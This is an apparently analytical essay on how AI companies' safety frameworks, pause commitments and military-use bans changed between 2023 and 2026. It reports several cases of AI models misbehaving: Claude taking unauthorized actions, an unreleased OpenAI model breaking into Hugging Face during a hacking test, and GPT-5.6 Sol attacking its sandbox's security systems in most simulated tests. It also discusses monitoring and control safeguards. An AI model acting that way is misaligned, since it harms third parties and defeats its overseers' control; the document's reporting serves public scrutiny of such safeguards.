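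The threshold may be close on either reading. ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate does not establish whether a model has crossed the threshold, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with the previous year's rather than with that of 2018–2024, and AI was not the only cause.

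The other edit, made in 2026, stated that Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Anthropic could have done so without this statement, but the edit illustrates how the promise had changed since 2023, when Anthropic specified when it would have to pause.

Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened outside scrutiny by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. These changes partly address the objection that Anthropic chooses its own reviewers.

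Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and the rules for updates between Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had 30 days to publish a discussion of any internal model that it judged to pose significant extra risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company failed to do this for its Mythos model. If so, Anthropic clearly broke a reporting rule, and critics could identify the breach because the rule set a 30-day deadline.

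Anthropic's page listed eight versions at the end of May. METR's list has nine, which suggests at least one later revision, unless METR counts them differently. Anthropic provides a marked-up comparison for each of the three small updates but not for version 3.0, which changed the most. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so almost all of the text in a comparison would be marked.

### The delay of November 2026

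By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had already paused some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved pretraining researchers to security and safeguards. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

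In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay announcing that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

News reports described the delay differently. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Gangwar's (2026) headline, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, could mean either. The essay's paragraph on the delay, which StanislavKrym reproduces, makes clear that the six weeks apply to pretraining. Lotz lists paused launches separately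 among the essay's voluntary steps, and Eadicicco may have meant those. The distinction matters because a delay in pretraining does not stop a company from releasing models it has already trained or using them in its research.

Amodei wrote that training the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic needed the weeks mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. According to Dearnaley, the essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

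The essay contains one other new restraint. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Amodei called it an experiment and a "first small step". He wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

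The 14-day rule sets an exact length of time but leaves most other terms loosely defined. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when training has finished, and much safety research also makes models more useful. Anthropic can also continue the research with older models in the meantime.

### How much do the delays slow anything down?

Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That gap is a reasonable standard for judging how much the delay sets Anthropic back, but a poor one for judging how much time the world gains.

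Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay these by about two months and three and a half to five months respectively.

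These figures come from modeling events that nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence. The comparison between the two measures is more believable, because a restriction on every new AI model should have a larger total effect than a single postponement.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer inadequate almost beyond words. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85. Even if self-improvement takes another six generations of Claude to become truly dangerous, which Häggström calls an optimistic assumption, six 14-day waits add up to twelve weeks. Whether that is trivial depends on how close the danger is, and the two men disagree about that.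 Amodei believes companies can learn to build AI safely while they keep building it, but Häggström wants them to stop.

A commenter called Archimedes asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its computing power for later stages anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic would have done in November without the delay, but METR's staff might be able to, because they now work inside the company with employee-like access.

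### Does a chosen delay replace a promised one?

In one way the November decision resembles the 2023 policy more than the 2026 policy. Anthropic judged its safeguards inadequate for the next model and held back training until they improved, as version 1.0 would have required. It did so alone, although it had justified version 3.0 by arguing that pausing alone might backfire. A company can believe without contradiction that it can manage a pause of six weeks and not one of six months, but the decision does show that competition allowed more restraint than version 3.0 implied.

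Conditions had also changed since February. Several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some training. A company loses less ground by delaying when its main rival is slowing down too. Anthropic also had $81 billion of new money. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not panic, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

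The same chief executive made a promise to pause, gave it up when he expected rivals to press ahead, and delayed a model when the pressure eased and the dangers became more obvious. Amodei says the rapid progress of recent months changed his mind about speed, which is roughly what Patell and Guest call a "type shift". Even so, circumstances seem to explain his decisions better than his character does.

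Relying on circumstances is a problem because they can change back. Under the old promise, at least as people understood it, employees, rivals and governments knew in advance what would make Anthropic stop. Staff had a deadline, and critics had a standard to quote. A delay that the company chooses provides none of this beforehand. The teams Anthropic reassigned in the summer had criteria for going back to their old jobs, but the paragraph announcing the delay does not specify how secure or well aligned the next model must be before pretraining can begin. If Anthropic starts in January, outsiders will have to take its word that it has met the higher standard.

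Amodei did make one broad promise in the essay, writing that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In 2023 a test result was supposed to trigger a pause, whereas this promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, and they have a strong incentive to keep believing that they can build AI safely.

He seems to recognise the weakness of such promises, because he also wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic adopted a similar rule for itself in 2023, but the legislation would also apply to its rivals, and the government would decide when a company had broken it.

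## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023–2026

Anthropic gave up most of its promise to pause because it did not want to stop while rivals continued. OpenAI had once promised to help a rival under certain conditions. In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, might become a race that left too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

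OpenAI has never publicly invoked this clause. In a 2023 essay on planning for AGI, it still cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways it had tied its incentives to a good outcome. The new principles it published in April 2026 left the clause out. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise, and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* described a shift in emphasis from safety to sharing the economic benefits of AI. But OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter. The clause was still on the company's website in June 2026, and its safety news page still linked to the document in November. The promise has therefore quietly fallen out of use, but a future chief executive could revive it by quoting it.

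The clause was always going to be hard to trigger. OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are to building AGI. The leading US companies are also so evenly matched that if one had an even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI probably would too, and it could deny that the other company was ahead. The clause suited a small non-profit laboratory in 2018 better than it suits a large business whose investors expect it to compete.

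### Two versions of the framework

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023, labelling it "Beta" and calling it a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The second version is dated 15 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical only |
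| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Release | Only if the risk is medium or lower after safeguards | At High, only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Only if the risk is high or lower after safeguards | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would be good enough |
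| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse decisions | Company leadership, advised by the same group; a board committee oversees decisions |
| Competitor clause | None | OpenAI may reduce safeguards under stated conditions |

Dropping the two lower levels changed little, since OpenAI said it had not used them in its work under the framework. The change of categories mattered more. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger counts as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

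OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and moved it to its ordinary rules on how people may use its products. The 2023 version had defined critical persuasion as the ability to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society would have to deal with much of this problem but thought OpenAI still had to do its part. He has a point, because a model that persuasive could easily cause severe harm. OpenAI did not explain which criterion persuasion failed, though it could have argued that nobody can measure such an ability well.

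OpenAI also moved nuclear threats and most of "model autonomy" into a new group of Research Categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. One of these is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman found the second version more sensibly organised and welcomed its attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. The first version had covered that danger in one "extremely frustrating" sentence. He still thought the second version "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is weak in the same way, since OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient.

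### The competitor clause and its conditions

The second version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

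The last condition goes further than Anthropic's competitor clause of October 2024 because it sets a minimum level of protection. But that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, so it can be very low. If a rival released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still be more careful than the rival, although it would also have to show that this added little to the risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause and quoted Max Tegmark among the critics.

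OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction under this clause. It may not need to, because another part of the framework also lets it take rivals' models into account. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from models that other companies have already released. If that baseline is high, the group could accept weaker safeguards, and that part of the framework does not require OpenAI to publish the adjustment.

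### A boardroom crisis, departures and a new structure

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. OpenAI had planned its first framework before the dismissal. It described the framework, and a new team to run it, in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit at the beginning of November, and released the framework itself about a month after the dismissal.

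The crisis probably mattered more for how the framework worked afterwards. The board could formally reverse the leadership's decisions about a dangerous model, but the new directors had just seen their predecessors lose their seats after overruling the chief executive.

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI more capable than people, left the company. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board, which can delay a release until it is satisfied about safety, according to OpenAI (2025). People could cite that month's events as evidence that OpenAI's safety policy had become either weaker or stronger.

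According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. The 2025 framework gives the main duties to the Safety Advisory Group, so moving staff between teams would not by itself break any promise. The advice could still get worse.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of a non-profit foundation. It also ended the cap on investors' returns, which it had cited in 2023 alongside the Charter clause. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the restructuring with the removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the statements year by year and shows that the word was dropped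 in the 2024 version, which OpenAI cut to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That sentence closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, so the deletion is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI came to care less about safety.

Competition and imitation are enough to explain the competitor clause without any of these events. Anthropic, which had no comparable upheaval, had added one six months earlier, and OpenAI acknowledges in the notes to its second version that it drew on the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI also gives the growing number of companies building frontier models as a reason for the revision. Investors may have had some influence too, since OpenAI was already planning its restructuring in early 2025.

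### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the framework. But in the system card, the safety report that comes with a release, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and was treating it as High only as a precaution.

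The framework defines High in a table that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. For cybersecurity, it requires protection against thieves and malicious users. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own, for example by deceiving its developers.

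The risks column describes two dangers: attackers could carry out many more cyberattacks, and a model could, in "conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", get past OpenAI's own restrictions and monitoring.

The Midas Project, which had noticed Anthropic removing its White House commitments from its website, argued that OpenAI had broken its own rule. The model had triggered the High level, but OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deploying it (Fortune (2026)). The group could also appeal to SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

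OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the system card, where it had tried to clarify the wording. According to Fortune, OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the misalignment safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, so it did not think the safeguards were required.

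A sensible argument supports this reading. A safeguard is meant to reduce a risk, and a model that cannot act for long without human direction is less likely to escape its developer's control. The column is also headed "guidelines", which sounds looser than "rules". And although OpenAI's system card described a model that could take on long-running tasks, the framework's definition of long-range autonomy requires more, something like carrying out a whole cyberattack alone, including tricking people where necessary.

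The text favours the Midas Project's reading, however. The safeguards column has a condition about large-scale internal use but none about autonomy, though OpenAI could have added one. Elsewhere the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that a developer can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are adequate. This suggests that a lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, with evidence in a safeguards report, rather than a reason for the requirement not to apply. Ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman had also read cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

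The Midas Project's charge is also incomplete. The clause concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to customers would not by itself have broken it. The group needed to show that OpenAI's staff were using the model widely without the safeguards, which is hard to establish from outside.

OpenAI may well have intended this reading from the beginning. But it first published the reading in the system card for the first model the clause applied to, when the stricter reading might have required more work before launch. Outsiders therefore had no earlier explanation to compare it with. Stating the reading in the April 2025 table would have prevented the argument.

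### Astra and the summer pause

Six months later, the framework's strictest rule became relevant. A model has Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Under the safeguards column for this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

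On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, but continued other work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

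A separate incident had already disrupted training. Earlier that summer, during a test of its hacking ability, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

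It is hard to tell how much of this the framework caused. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical, and that OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to Hugging Face "specifically". The company's own post gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the two-week pause had come after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to make the company's training systems more secure. Most likely, the incident prompted the two-week pause, and the possible Critical rating led to the stricter controls on Astra and helped prolong the delay of the largest run.

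Altman described the decision more broadly, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios took this as a sign of misalignment in Astra, but OpenAI based the rating on the model's hacking ability and later called Astra its most aligned model. In the same month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios noted that this reversed the companies' usual roles.

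### What OpenAI released, and on what terms

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, though it still held back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had taken over a computer through a well-protected web browser and had combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of that system. In a test on 20 recent serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

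OpenAI judged in the same post that its safeguards were now good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the second test with the Hugging Face incident in mind, so it mainly shows that Astra avoids a mistake OpenAI already knew about.

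OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The public version had extra monitoring that could interrupt a task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In November the company announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work.

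Less than four weeks passed between the first public warning and the release. The rule is meant to get safeguards finished, so a short delay is not necessarily a failure. The rule did burden OpenAI, which estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

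It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the halt rule exactly. Some work on Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which it may have done within days. A stricter part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development, but OpenAI again decides what is sufficient. No outsider had to agree that the safeguards were adequate before training resumed.

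The two cases of 2026 still suggest that clear wording helps. When the clause was ambiguous, OpenAI chose the reading that let it release GPT-5.3-Codex without further safeguards. When the framework used the plain word "halt", the company slowed down and cited the framework as a reason. The circumstances also differed, since by the second case a model had just broken into another company's systems and the whole industry was under scrutiny. But employees who wanted to delay Astra could quote the rule, and executives would have had to explain ignoring it.

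### A rule overtaken by its own threshold

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. In May 2026 it published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore worked out the safeguards for its first Critical model while that model was in development, and announced them in blog posts and a system card.

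This was partly reasonable, because the engineers who had to contain Astra knew much more about the problem than anyone did in 2025. But a company that sets a standard in the same month it judges its own compliance can easily choose one it is able to meet. Anthropic had described the same temptation when it explained why it abandoned its undefined higher safety levels.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The entries on its safety news page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version of the Preparedness Framework.

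OpenAI has since begun to make an argument much like Anthropic's. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) summarises a post of 30 November in which OpenAI said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind. OpenAI proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, but did not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass. Until OpenAI publishes its new framework, the 2025 rule still commits it to halt at Critical whether or not its rivals do, unless it invokes the competitor clause. If the new version makes a halt depend on what rivals do, OpenAI will have followed the change Anthropic made in February 2026.

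## Company bans on weapons and military use, 2018–2026

Some AI companies have also promised to keep their technology out of weapons or war, a simpler commitment than their safety frameworks. These bans are the industry's nearest equivalent to Monroe's promises not to interfere in Europe or with existing colonies, because both limit the conduct of whoever makes the promise. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each loosened their bans. In 2026, Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits, and the Pentagon excluded it as a security risk.

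### Google's list of 2018

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Dozens resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract and, days later, published principles for its use of AI, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

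Google's *AI Principles* ended with four kinds of application that the company would not "design or deploy":

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. If there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
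3. Surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything whose purpose conflicts with human rights or with generally accepted international law.

The first entry is hardly a ban, since Google would weigh the harm against the benefits itself. The second is firmer, but it might not have ruled out Project Maven. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage can help an analyst track refugees or choose a target. Google could have said that the software's principal purpose was to sort images, and the employees who resigned could have replied that it directly facilitated killing. The third depends on norms that governments dispute.

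Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with governments and the military in areas other than weapons, as Digital Trends reported at the time. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, which Google could accept without changing its list. Google had also warned that the list "may evolve" as the company gained experience.

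### What Google removed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted all four entries. It replaced them with a section on "responsible development and deployment", according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with "user goals", social responsibility, human rights and generally accepted international law.

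International law and human rights appear in both texts, but in 2018 Google named things it would not build, while in 2025 it described how it would build things and named nothing it would refuse. The new reference to "user goals" is also hard to reconcile with restraint if the user is an army. Google deleted its earlier refusals, so it did not need to reinterpret them, and anyone could see the deletion by comparing the two pages.

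James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post, saying that the technology had changed a great deal since the principles were written in 2018. They also wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should cooperate on AI that, among other things, "supports national security" (Fortune, 2025).

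That is a reasonable argument for working with the armed forces of democracies, but a poor one for removing the ban entirely. Google could have met that need by making an exception for the defence of democratic countries and keeping the ban for everyone else. A wish to help democracies also doesn't explain why the company dropped its promise about surveillance that violates international norms.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Strictly, Google amended the promise, as it had reserved the right to do. But that distinction would not help an employee who stayed in 2018 because of the list, or a customer who trusted it. Google had warned that the list "may evolve" without suggesting that it might abolish it.

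Pichai ran Google in both 2018 and 2025, so a change of chief executive doesn't explain the reversal. When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he reportedly insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes, but in 2025 he co-signed the explanation for dropping the weapons ban. The change came two weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, which may have affected the timing. Competition probably mattered more. OpenAI and Meta had both started accepting military customers in the previous thirteen months, and a company that kept its ban was leaving that business to them. Google's staff had also lost some of their power. The company gave way to a staff petition in 2018, but in April 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

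### OpenAI and Meta

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January the company published a shorter policy that still banned using its services to develop or use weapons, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer. After the Intercept noticed the deletion, a spokesperson said some national security work fitted the company's mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency.

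OpenAI soon began to read the remaining ban more narrowly. In December 2024 it announced that it would work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on systems to defend US forces against drones. It said this complied with its policies because the work did not involve systems designed to harm others. A device for shooting down drones is still a weapon in ordinary English, so OpenAI was in effect reading "weapons" as "weapons against people". New readings often start with cases like this one, where the purpose is defensive and easy to sympathise with.

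Meta instead kept its general ban on military use and added an exception for selected users. Its acceptable use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. In November 2024, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. It later extended the permission to several allied governments.

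Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta had not authorised this, but it could not take back a model people had already downloaded. So the ban had mostly constrained users who were inclined to obey it, including the US government's own contractors. This gives Meta's change the best practical justification of the three, but it also suggests that the original promise had little value from the start.

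### The limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

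In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's new platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

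Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. His argument for the limit on weapons was that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

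Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

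The disputed wording had hardly changed, but in this case the customer gave it a new meaning. Hegseth was already defence secretary when his department signed the July 2025 agreement with both limits in force. Eight months later, when the company insisted on those limits, he treated it as a threat.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for the company. Congress passed the law before her after growing worried about attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. She found that Anthropic did not meet that definition, and that the government had punished it for criticising official views on AI.

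Lin relied heavily on the Pentagon's own documents. Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum that he wrote after Hegseth announced the decision. One reason he gave was that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government stopped pressing the point. Lin set aside that designation and blocked Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

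On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The law in that case, which dates from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the relevant question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

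On the point about access, the majority reasoned that Anthropic can build its preferences into new versions of Claude, which it trains and the Pentagon will need. The judges noted that such built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On free speech, they concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions about regulation.

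The two rulings are compatible as readings of two statutes, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the one before her. They are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin seems more convincing on that question, since Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's conduct in the press as raising the risk. The appeals court's strongest point is that refusing a contract term differs from expressing an opinion.

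Its reading of "manipulate" is worrying, however, because every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so almost any of them could be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the word meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

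Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rules, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but other agencies may use Claude. Some reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. On 29 September, four days after the company lost its appeal, Amodei joined Trump in signing the White House accord.

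### The exceptions inside Anthropic's limits

Critics of Anthropic point out that its two limits were narrow and already had exceptions, and the court record supports this. By January 2026, its terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had announced in 2024 that it would make exceptions for selected government agencies, but someone who read only its general policy would have expected the Pentagon to face tighter limits than it did.

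The two limits are also narrowly worded. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not protect foreigners, and a ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not stop Claude from suggesting a target to an officer who then approves the strike. Press reports in the court record connect Claude with the January raid that captured Maduro, and neither limit would have ruled out using it there. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

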